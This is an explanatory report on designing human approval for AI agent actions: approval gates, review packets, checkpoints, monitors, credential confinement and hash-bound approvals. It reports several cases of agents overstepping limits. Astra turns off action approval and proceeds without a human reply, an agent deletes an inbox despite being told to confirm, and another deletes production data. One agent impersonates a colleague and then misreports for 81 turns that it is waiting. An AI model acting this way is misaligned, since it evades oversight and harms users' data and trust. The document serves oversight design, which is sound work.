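Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 people to try the system on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Two thought the system asked for approval about as often as it should, and two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. This was a small group using an unfamiliar tool for an hour, but the complaint about the cart fits the rule that approval should depend on how hard an action is to undo, since a person can easily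 empty a cart.

A company can also let a reviewer approve a kind of action once, so that later actions of that kind go through without review. AWS advises tying each of these standing approvals to a specific command, resource or set of parameters. For riskier actions, it advises either excluding them from standing approvals or asking the reviewer to reconfirm at intervals. The manager might safely pre-approve refunds under $20 to customers the company billed twice for one order, but if she pre-approved all refunds, she would no longer review any of them before they went out.

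### When the agent decides whether to ask

OpenAI took a different approach with ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, training the model itself to stop and ask before actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In tests reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considered this an underestimate because the test had wrongly counted many cases as failures. The agent did better on critical actions, asking every time before financial transactions and changes to permissions, and 99.9% of the time before high-stakes messages.

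Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers seven models from GPT-5.2 onwards, which asked before acting in 91 to 94% of general cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship at the time, scored 93% in general cases, 99% for high-stakes messages and 98% for financial transactions. GPT-5.5 had scored 100% for financial transactions, but the tests may have changed between the two reports, so small differences mean little. Still, if an agent failed to ask before 2% of payments, about five of 240 refunds would go out unapproved.

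OpenAI gives its models a confirmation policy, written instructions on when to ask for confirmation, which it can revise without retraining the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the policy reduced unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or disclosures, from 18.8% to 8.0% of tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, which was released in September 2026. The tests used realistic workplace software with deliberately ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so these rates don't represent ordinary use.

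Astra without the policy therefore did better than its predecessor with it. But even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the tests for that mistake, so a better model reduces the need for a gate on payments but doesn't remove it.

A gate that works only if the agent asks for review fails when the agent doesn't recognise that an action is consequential. The mistake that makes an action harmful can also stop the agent from asking about it. For example, an agent told to ask about doubtful refunds won't ask about one it has confidently miscalculated. Its average score on a test may therefore overstate how often it asks when it matters.

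The catch rate in the cost rule has to be multiplied by the share of harmful actions that the agent asks about. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. The agent asked for confirmation 92% of the time in OpenAI's tests, so users would have to catch nearly every mistake they were asked about to reduce the risk that much. If they caught half, the risk would fall by about 46%.

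An agent may also ask for permission and then act without a person's reply. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where it could attack targets outside its assignment. Astra often tried to get the user's permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its written reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated. The institute cautions that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

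An agent with enough access can turn off the approval requirement itself. OpenAI reran its staff's past coding tasks in simulation, and in one of them the agent, Astra, had to set up a helper that would run every hour and fix failing code checks. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. Serious flags of any kind were rare, at 34 in 54,218 tasks, but cases like this are a good reason to keep approval settings where the agent can't change them.

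A gate enforced by the system avoids these problems because it doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. AWS recommends checking the tier at the gateway, the software that every tool call has to pass through. If the gateway refuses any refund without a recorded approval, an agent that has been misled or fails to request approval can't issue one. AWS also recommends using fixed rules to decide which actions are risky. A language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent could be misled by the same hidden instructions and approve the action. ActionGuard's judge could have this weakness if an attacker's text reaches it.

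Fixed rules are cruder, however, because software can check the amount and recipient of a payment but not whether the user meant to pay. It also can't easily distinguish a harmless click from one that makes a purchase. One remedy is to give the agent narrow tools. For example, refunds are easier to hold for approval when the agent issues them through a dedicated tool than when it clicks through a website.

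Companies can combine the two. OpenAI offers confirmation policies alongside automated review of risky tool calls, and lets business customers restrict Astra to approved websites and applications. In its coding agent, Codex, a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox, a confined computing environment. For payments and external messages, companies should rely on the enforced gate and treat the agent's own questions as an extra.

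### Reviewing the plan

A person can also review the agent's plan before work begins. Magentic-UI shows a list of steps that the user can edit, and it starts only when the user accepts them. If the agent later needs a new plan, the user must approve that too. Because a task may take hours, correcting a misunderstanding at this stage can prevent a lot of wasted work. The user may also know something the agent doesn't. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it.

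But a plan can't include facts that the agent hasn't found yet. Magentic-UI's median plan had two steps on three of the four sets of tasks used to test it. A plan for the refund task might be "find the customers who were overcharged, then refund them and write to them". The manager would rightly approve it, and the agent would still pay 30 people by mistake. She could catch the mistake in the plan only if it defined an overcharge and she noticed that the definition included price rises.

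*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in planning helps them judge when to trust an agent. The results cover 248 people recruited online, who each worked through six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's. It wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

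Three of the agent's six plans were sound and three were flawed. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct result, and counted an answer as right if the person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was about 0.50 in every group, the same score a person would get by trusting all six original plans. Most participants came close to doing that. They were right about the sound plans 75 to 97% of the time but about the flawed ones only 3 to 27%.

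Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, but editing didn't make them more discerning. It slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, because people damaged good ones. In a task about setting alarms, the agent succeeded 89 to 95% of the time with its own plan and 75 to 82% when people could edit it. The simple rule leaves out this kind of harm, where the reviewer interferes with something that was right.

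In two tasks, editing the agent's plan and correcting its actions fixed different errors. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Of the people who could edit the plan, 10–13% got a correct result. Nobody who had to accept the plan did, even if they could correct individual actions. In the travel task, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked the wrong itinerary while carrying it out. Editing the plan didn't help, but correcting actions raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%.

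The participants were handling imaginary money and had no special knowledge of the tasks, so a finance manager might do better with her own company's refunds. Mozannar and colleagues found some support for this using a language model to simulate the user. On a set of research questions, the agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve them. That user could also help during the work and supply an answer if the agent had none, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to planning.

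Plan review is therefore useful for correcting the aim and the method, especially if the reviewer has information the agent lacks, but it is a poor substitute for approving the payments.

### Checkpoints, and steps that add up

A checkpoint is a pause partway through the task, when the agent has gathered the facts but hasn't yet acted on them. The best place for one is usually just before the first action the company can't fully undo. In the refund task, that point is 9:55, when the manager can see 240 names and amounts and no money has been sent.

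Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up across them. Suppose an agent deletes a backup to free space. The deletion looks reversible because the company could make another copy from the original file. The agent then overwrites the original, which also looks reversible to anyone who assumes the backup still exists. Now both copies are gone. Labeling each type of action as reversible or irreversible wouldn't prevent this, because whether anyone can undo the overwrite depends on whether the backup still exists.

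Amounts add up in the same way. If the company holds only refunds above $500 for review, an agent can pay out $18,600 in smaller refunds without triggering one. Information can add up too. If an agent copies customers' names into one shared document and their debts into another, anyone who can open both can match the names to the debts.

OpenAI found signs of a similar problem in dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026, which run on Astra. It gave them sequences of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without notice. The agents sometimes overstepped in a moderately serious way, for example by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. This happened in 8.6% of tests with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of tests with ten. No test led to a severe breach. Some increase is unsurprising because a longer run offers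 more chances to go wrong, but the increase means that an agent's record on short tasks is a poor guide to how long it can go unchecked.

A designer can set checkpoints on totals as well as on single actions. For example, the software could pause the agent once it has paid out $1,000, contacted 20 customers or completed five tasks since the last review. The reviewer should then see the combined effect of the agent's actions since that review, as well as the next action.

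### Reviewing the final release

Some work can stay in draft until the end. A coding agent can write and test a change in isolation, and an agent preparing a report can save it where only the reviewer will see it. The reviewer then decides once whether to release the result. Reviewing at the end interrupts the work least and lets her judge the actual product rather than a prediction of it, but it works only if nothing has left the draft area before the review.

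Reviewers may also be reluctant to send finished work back. One participant in the Magentic-UI study asked for six recipes, received five, and decided that this was "probably good enough". Another noticed that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial site and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Those shortcuts were reasonable in a test with nothing at stake, but a manager with 240 finished letters to review might be tempted to take them too.

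For the refund task, she could agree on what counts as an overcharge before the agent starts, then approve the list and the letter's wording together at 9:55. The software would enforce that second approval. Another review before the emails go out would be worth adding only for failed refunds, so that nobody gets a letter about money that never arrived.

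## What must the reviewer be shown?

At 9:55, before any money or letters have gone out, the finance manager opens the request to approve 240 refunds. She can still change the outcome, but only if she notices from the review packet that something is wrong. The packet is everything the software shows her when it requests a decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on agents that work with little supervision, argues that reviewers need an independent basis for their judgement and are not a meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence.

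### A poor packet and a good one

A poor packet contains little more than the agent's own summary:

> **Approval needed: customer refunds**
>
> I reviewed the billing records and found 240 customers we overcharged. The refunds total $18,600, an average of $77.50 each. I have checked the amounts and everything looks correct. The emails are ready to send.
>
> Buttons: Approve all / Reject all

The total and the average are accurate, but they don't show that one refund is for $4,200, and the manager has nothing to check the agent's work against. The first two columns below make up a better packet for the same refunds. The third is commentary on the mistake each part helps her avoid.

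| Part | What the manager sees | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Action and target | Issue 240 Stripe refunds totalling $18,600 to the listed customers, then email them the attached letter. **Check first: $4,200 goes to an account opened last week. The next largest refund is $180.** | Approving the right kind of action for the wrong person or amount |
| Present state | No refund or letter has gone out. None of these charges has an earlier refund (Stripe records, 9:54). | Paying twice, or deciding after the fact |
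| Change | $9,870 to 168 customers who paid twice for one order; $4,530 to 71 who paid more than last month; $4,200 to one with no earlier invoice | Missing an odd group inside a plausible total |
| Reason | Your request: "Find customers we overcharged, refund them and write to them." | Approving work nobody asked for |
| Evidence | Each row opens the invoices and the Stripe charge side by side. | Taking the agent's word |
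| Assumed, or not found | The agent counted every increase since last month as an overcharge. It searched the billing folder for a price notice and found none. It could not open the sales contracts. For the new account, it assumed the correct price was $0. | Mistaking a gap in the search for a fact |
| If you approve | Refunds start at once. Letters follow two minutes later. | Thinking that "approve" only saves a draft |
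| If you reject | Nothing goes out for the rows you reject. Billing staff check them, and the other rows can go ahead. | Approving bad rows to avoid delaying good ones |
| Undoing it | Staff can cancel a refund only briefly. After that, you have to ask the customer to pay again. Nobody can recall the letters after 30 seconds. | Counting on an undo that doesn't exist |
| Expiry | Noon today, or earlier if a charge changes. If you don't answer, nothing goes out. | Approving a situation that no longer exists |

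Suppose that 29 of the 30 wrong refunds in this example are for price rises and the last is the $4,200 refund of the new customer's entire first payment. If the 29 are of average size for the price-rise group, the 30 mistakes would cost about $6,050. The earlier estimate of $2,325 used the average over all 240 refunds, which is the figure she sees in the poor packet.

Approval forms often leave out what the agent assumed or failed to find. "No price notice found" could mean that prices didn't change, that the notice was in another folder, or that the agent had no permission to open it. The manager may remember the price rise herself, but only if something prompts her.

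The evidence also has to be quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking an answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to a folder of 5,000 invoices would not be enough, because the manager would have to repeat the agent's search.

The wording matters as much as the fields. *The Decision Packet* (2026), an essay by a developer who reviews his agents' questions this way, describes a packet of 15 decisions in which the buttons, filters and recommendations all worked. He answered none of them, because the agent had filled the rows with internal test codes and jargon that made no sense outside its own session. Once the rows were rewritten in plain language, he decided all 15 in one sitting. This is one person's experience, but it suggests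 a quick check in which a colleague who hasn't seen the agent's work reads one row and explains what each button would do.

### Why the packet has to come from the action

The agent wrote every word of the poor packet. If it has misunderstood what it did, its summary will repeat the misunderstanding.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A packet built from the tool calls would show the reviewer a change to a user account and a message to the wrong person, whereas one built from the agent's reports would show only a harmless delay.

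The same researchers studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude read and labelled each run once, so these percentages are approximate. They still suggest that a reviewer could often find the problem in the record when the agents' summaries leave it out.

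A run's final message may not come from any agent. In 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, the five-agent system mentioned earlier, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding program then produced the final answer itself. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a text search, so the count doesn't depend on Claude's labels.

Software can fill in most of the good packet without asking the agent. The tool call contains the action, the target and the amount. Stripe's records supply the present state, and the company's rules determine when the request expires. A log of the agent's searches shows which ones returned nothing. The agent needs to write only the assumptions, and the packet should label them as the agent's. Some developers remove all of the agent's prose from what an automated reviewer reads. The software also needs to keep proof of what it showed the reviewer.

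### Three studies of how to display an agent's work

A complete record is useful, but few people will read one that runs to hundreds of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, to find a better way to display an agent's steps. All the participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

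The first study used Magentic-UI, the experimental agent whose ActionGuard filter selects the actions that need approval. Its standard display lists every step, with summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to a shopping cart, collecting tuna recipes, and comparing the prices of annual passes and day tickets at an aquarium. The result was wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

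Most of the errors were small steps with large effects. In six aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed the agent's log, which recorded three added items when the cart held two. People also found the display long and repetitive, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else.

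For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Each display came with three finished tasks, one with a right answer and two with wrong ones. Twelve participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the answers were correct.

- **Flowchart:** boxes and arrows show the agent's main actions in order, with links to screenshots.
- **Citation:** a short text explains the answer, and its underlined phrases open the supporting screenshots.
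- **Specification:** a checklist shows what must be true for the answer to be right, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The displays were used with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. But the participants' comments help explain the flowchart's poor result. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows a reasonable process even when one step went wrong. Participants praised the list of assumptions, and one ranked the specification first because it was the only display that showed what the agent had been unable to find. However, the specification lacked context, and participants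 went back to the full record eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

The third study tested a new interface that linked the specification to the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, so participants could tell "not found" from "contradicted". Clicking a requirement or assumption took the participant to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight outputs each, four with this interface and four with a version of the old one. Half the outputs were wrong.

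The researchers report their results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of how much individual results vary:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and old displays, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate such differences. For two separate groups with N results in total, J is about 1 − 3/(4N − 9). By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

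Participants who missed an error rated their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, at 3.64 on average with the old display and 4.82 with the new one. Dividing the difference of 1.18 by the standard deviation, about 1.35, gives an effect size of 0.88. Correcting for the small sample of 22 results (J = 0.96) lowers this to 0.85 (Hedges' g).

| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
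|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all outputs | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence, when people missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

People who found an error found it about 40 seconds sooner with the new display, but accuracy barely changed. The percentages correspond to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the old display and 37 with the new one. The other published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from good outputs that people no longer rejected.

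With 12 participants, the intervals are very wide, and the one for confidence barely excludes zero. The direction is still worrying, because a reviewer who is sure of a wrong answer has little reason to look again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks are the cause. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own record, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. A packet for the refunds should base its ticks on Stripe's records or the invoices, and show a question mark where no such source exists.

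### People check, but often for the wrong thing

A larger experiment on coding also found that a tick can give false reassurance. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the automated checks fail. In the other two, it had a "silent" defect that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

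Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts, or 39%. Of the 43 attempts in which they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34. Most people did check the code, as the researchers found by tracing what happened in each attempt:

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
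| Looked at a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus two by other routes |

The largest loss was between the first two stages, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, for example, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning an ordinary example wouldn't reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

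In five attempts, people had evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant. A packet that only attached the evidence would not have helped them. The packet would need to show the expected result next to the actual one, for example "balance should be $0, code gives $50".

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions did. They were no more likely to check in the second round, but their checks seem to have been better targeted. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% shouldn't be read as a general catch rate.

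A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the researchers treat it as suggestive.

Dissanayake and colleagues propose that future systems explain what a passed check establishes and highlight the requirements it didn't cover. They haven't tested this proposal, but it takes little work to add. For the refunds, the system could follow "All 240 amounts match the invoices" with "This check did not test whether the invoiced price was correct."

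### Finding the choices an agent does not report

Somebody has to work out which assumptions and untested requirements belong in the packet. An agent can list the ones it recognises, but it may not realise that it made a choice. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, give this job to a monitor, a separate AI model that looks through the record for decisions the user should verify. They call their approach evidence-grounded oversight, and it works in four steps:

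1. Ordinary software cuts the record into pieces, such as a tool call with its result, and labels each piece with its source.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviours. In a record of an agent's run, each behaviour joins a request, the agent's action and its response.
3. It links related behaviours, so that a decision early in a long task stays connected to its later effects.
4. The monitor compares this organised record with the user's requirements. It then reports each decision that needs checking, along with the evidence for it.

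The first three steps use no language model, so the monitor's evidence remains traceable to the original record.

The researchers tested eight models with and without this organised record. In one test, the models saw 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. With the organised record, all eight models more often pointed to at least one relevant piece of evidence, but the best did so in only 61% of sessions, up from 55%. Without the organised record, the average for three of the models fell from 67% on the shortest third of the sessions to 42% on the longest third.

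In another experiment, the researchers changed software's documented behaviour in ways that the existing tests didn't catch. The organised record raised the score for locating the altered code by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score for explaining the change by only about 0.03. Better organisation helps a model find the evidence much more than it helps the model understand it. People had a similar problem in the five coding attempts where they produced the evidence but misread it.

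The team also added the method to Codex for five research tasks based on real problems. In one, the agent's score had improved because data reserved for testing had leaked into training. In another, a check of an online service had passed because it reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. In all five tasks, Codex reported the problem only with the monitor. Five selected cases can't show how often the monitor would miss a problem or raise a false alarm.

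These experiments tested AI monitors, so they don't show that people decide better with a monitor's help. For the refunds, a monitor could add the question "Is it right to count these 71 price increases as overcharges?" with a link to the invoices. The monitor should only add questions to the packet. If it also removed rows it rated as safe, it would be another filter that hides alternatives from the reviewer.

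### Recording the reviewer's judgement first

Even a good packet can bias the reviewer. Once the manager has seen "refund $24", she is likely to look for reasons why $24 is right. One remedy is to have her record her own answer before the software shows the agent's.

*Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Paige Prostate*, from the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, covers software that flags prostate biopsy images that may show cancer and marks the most suspicious spot. In the study the FDA evaluated, 16 pathologists examined 527 images, 171 of them with cancer, once without the software and once with it. According to the AI company TinyFish, they had to enter their unaided classification in an electronic form before the assisted reading. TinyFish argues that without such a lasting record, the unaided step would be the first to be dropped under time pressure.

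That form was part of a clinical study, so hospitals may not all enforce the same sequence. The FDA's classification order requires less: pathologists should use the software only alongside their complete standard evaluation, and never as the primary diagnosis. The study also compared reading with and without the software, so it can't show whether judging first is better than seeing the software's answer first.

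Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, directly tested the order of judgment and advice with 240 trainee teachers in China, who chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. One group answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise, another saw the advice first, and a third group had no AI. Half the advice was deliberately misleading.

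| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first protected people against bad advice. When the advice was good, judging first lowered accuracy by one point, which was not a significant difference. The experiment was too small to rule out a real loss, though, and one is plausible because people may stick to their first answer. If the one-point loss were real, judging first would improve overall accuracy only when more than about 6% of the advice was wrong. In the refund task, 12.5% of the rows are wrong, so judging first would probably be worthwhile, ignoring the extra time it takes. It might not be worthwhile for an agent that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

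An earlier experiment, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, supports the same conclusion. Participants who judged a defendant's guilt before seeing an incorrect AI assessment were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first.

Judging first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Such designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent. None of the three forcing designs tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations, and they worked least well for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

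The kind of question used in a forcing design seems to matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some about both, and some about neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both kinds was no better. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a company that chose its design based on reviewers' preferences could easily pick the less effective one.

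The manager can't work out 240 refunds from scratch, but she could work out a few. The software might show her five customers' invoices with the agent's amounts hidden and ask what the company owes each customer. If she answers "nothing, we raised the price in October" and the agent has proposed a refund of $24, the disagreement exposes the faulty assumption behind the whole group.

### Several questions in one packet

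An agent that asks about each refund separately would interrupt the manager 240 times. *The Decision Packet* grew out of a smaller case, in which an agent checking websites for broken links stopped 14 times to ask a question, and the developer had to recall the context each time. He now has his agents collect related questions on one page, with a row for each decision, and he returns all his answers together.

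A single page also lets the reviewer compare refunds. If she doesn't know the usual amounts, a $4,200 refund looks unremarkable alone, but it stands out next to 239 refunds averaging $60. She may still approve the whole batch because a typical row looks fine. If she opened ten of the 240 rows at random, she would have about a 4% chance of seeing the $4,200 refund.

Sorting by amount puts that row at the top, but it wouldn't expose the 29 mistaken price increases, which are all of ordinary size. Grouping the rows by the rule the agent applied makes those easier to find. Five rows picked at random from all 240 have about a 49% chance of including at least one wrong refund, while five from the group of 71 price increases have a 93% chance. She still has to recognise the mistake when she opens it. The packet therefore needs to list outliers first and sort the rest into groups that could share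 a cause of error.

A button that accepts everything at once can undo this work. In the tool that *The Decision Packet* describes, "Take all remaining" accepts every undecided row that has a recommendation, including rows hidden by a filter. In the essay's example, a user filters the page to show only routine items, presses the button, and also approves a payments upgrade that should have waited. The essay advises settling the exceptions first. A safer design would limit the button to visible rows and leave out any row marked for individual attention, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember that precaution.

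The tool handles defaults more carefully. It marks the agent's recommendation but never selects it in advance, so an untouched page contains no decisions. It also records whether the reviewer chose each answer individually or in bulk. That record doesn't measure how closely she read, because she might study every row before accepting them all at once, or click through them one by one without reading.

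For the refunds, the software could block decisions on any group until the manager has decided on the $4,200 refund separately. She could then open five of the price increases, reject all 71 when she sees the mistake, and approve the 168 double payments. About 42 customers who are owed money would wait while billing staff sorted out their group, a small drawback compared with stopping all 30 wrong refunds.

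## How is an action held until it is approved, and tied to what was approved?

Once the finance manager has decided, the software has to carry out her decision and nothing else. That fails if the agent can pay customers without waiting for her, or if the list changes between her decision and the payment.

### Proposing without executing

PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026), a guide from a company that sells this kind of software, sets out the basic construction. For the refund task it would work like this:

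1. The developer gives the agent a tool for proposing refunds, in place of one that issues them.
2. The agent calls the tool with its list of 240 names and amounts. The tool saves the list in a queue and marks it "pending".
3. The software sends the manager the review packet, and she approves or rejects.
4. If she approves, a separate program outside the agent picks up the saved list and issues the refunds through Stripe. If she rejects, that program cancels the proposal and passes her reason to the agent.

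The agent has no payment tool, so it can't pay before the manager approves. The manager can also send the proposal back with comments for the agent to revise. The revised proposal then needs a new decision, because she has only seen the old one.

Sometimes the developer can also set the action in advance. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* walks engineers through a workflow for repairing an online shop. The software collects error logs and has an agent analyse them, and a person then decides whether to clear stored prices on one server. The developer wrote the action and the server's name into the workflow, so the agent can't change what the reviewer's approval will do, although a bad analysis could still mislead her. The refund task can't work this way because the agent has to supply the names and amounts.

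### Telling the agent to ask first

Writing "ask before you act" in an agent's instructions is much easier than enforcing a hold, but the agent may not comply. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, tried this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using.

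Yue had tested the agent on a small set of emails before giving it her real inbox, where the instruction failed because the inbox was too large. Ahmed's column mentions "compaction effects" as part of the problem. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that compaction saves a summary of a long conversation and removes the older messages from what the model reads. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", the model no longer has the rule. A queue outside the agent doesn't depend on the model's memory to hold an action for approval.

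### Keeping the credential away from the agent

An approval queue doesn't help if the agent can bypass it. Software needs a credential, such as a password or an access token, to act on an outside service. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that before agents, the person who approved a change to shared code typically held the token that authorised it. Now the agent may hold the token while a person reads the change elsewhere, so the change can go through without their approval.

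PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost production data in April 2026. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, its coding agent deleted the data in nine seconds using a token it had come across, and the last available backup was three months old. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane, speaking for the company, said that its hosting provider, Railway, had not warned that the token could also delete stored data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

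Bindschaedler and colleagues call the remedy credential confinement. Only the component that checks approvals holds the credential for the irreversible action. They describe three ways to arrange this, which a company can combine:

- The system issues a short-lived token for one specific action and gives it only to the checking component.
- The network blocks the agent from reaching the payment service directly.
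- The operating system keeps the credential out of the agent's reach and leaves it a single channel for requesting the action.

According to the researchers, coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically don't meet this standard, because the commands they run can access the user's credentials.

Hiding the credential from the agent isn't enough either, because the agent can still use it. Docker's *Credentials* describes a sandbox in which the agent sees only a placeholder, while a proxy, a program that relays its requests, adds the real credential outside. On Anthropic's hosted service, an agent can upload code to a shared repository without handling the token. These designs make it much harder for an attacker who has hijacked the agent to steal the credential. But a proxy that added the Stripe credential to every request would let the agent pay all 240 customers while the manager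 was still reading. To work as an approval gate, the proxy would have to check for her approval before adding the credential.

### Tying the approval to one exact list

Suppose the manager approves all 240 refunds at 9:58, including the 30 wrong ones. At 9:59 the agent finds three more customers and adds them, so the batch grows to 243 refunds and the total from $18,600 to $18,850. The log entry, "Manager approved customer refunds, 9:58", would seem to cover the larger batch too.

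To prevent this, the software can store a hash of the list with her approval. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives a different one. With a good hashing method, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

Just before paying, the software calculates the hash of the list it is about to use. The hash of the 243-row list doesn't match the hash of the list she approved, so no refunds go out, even to the original 240 customers. The software then asks her for a new decision, ideally showing the three additions at the top. If the delay matters, the company can pay from the saved 240-row list, whose hash still matches, and submit the three new customers separately.

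Comparing the number of rows and the total would catch this change, but would miss it if the agent replaced one customer with another who was owed the same amount, because there would still be 240 refunds worth $18,600. A hash would catch the replacement. The hash would also change if the software only sorted the rows differently, so the payment program should read the saved list instead of accepting a new copy from the agent. The hash also has to cover the letter to customers, or the agent could rewrite the letter after the manager approved it.

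She may also approve only part of the list. In the guarded-commit design, the software then records separate hashes of the original list, her changes, and the resulting list. If she removes the 71 price increases and the $4,200 refund, the payment program will accept only the remaining list of 168 refunds, worth $9,870.

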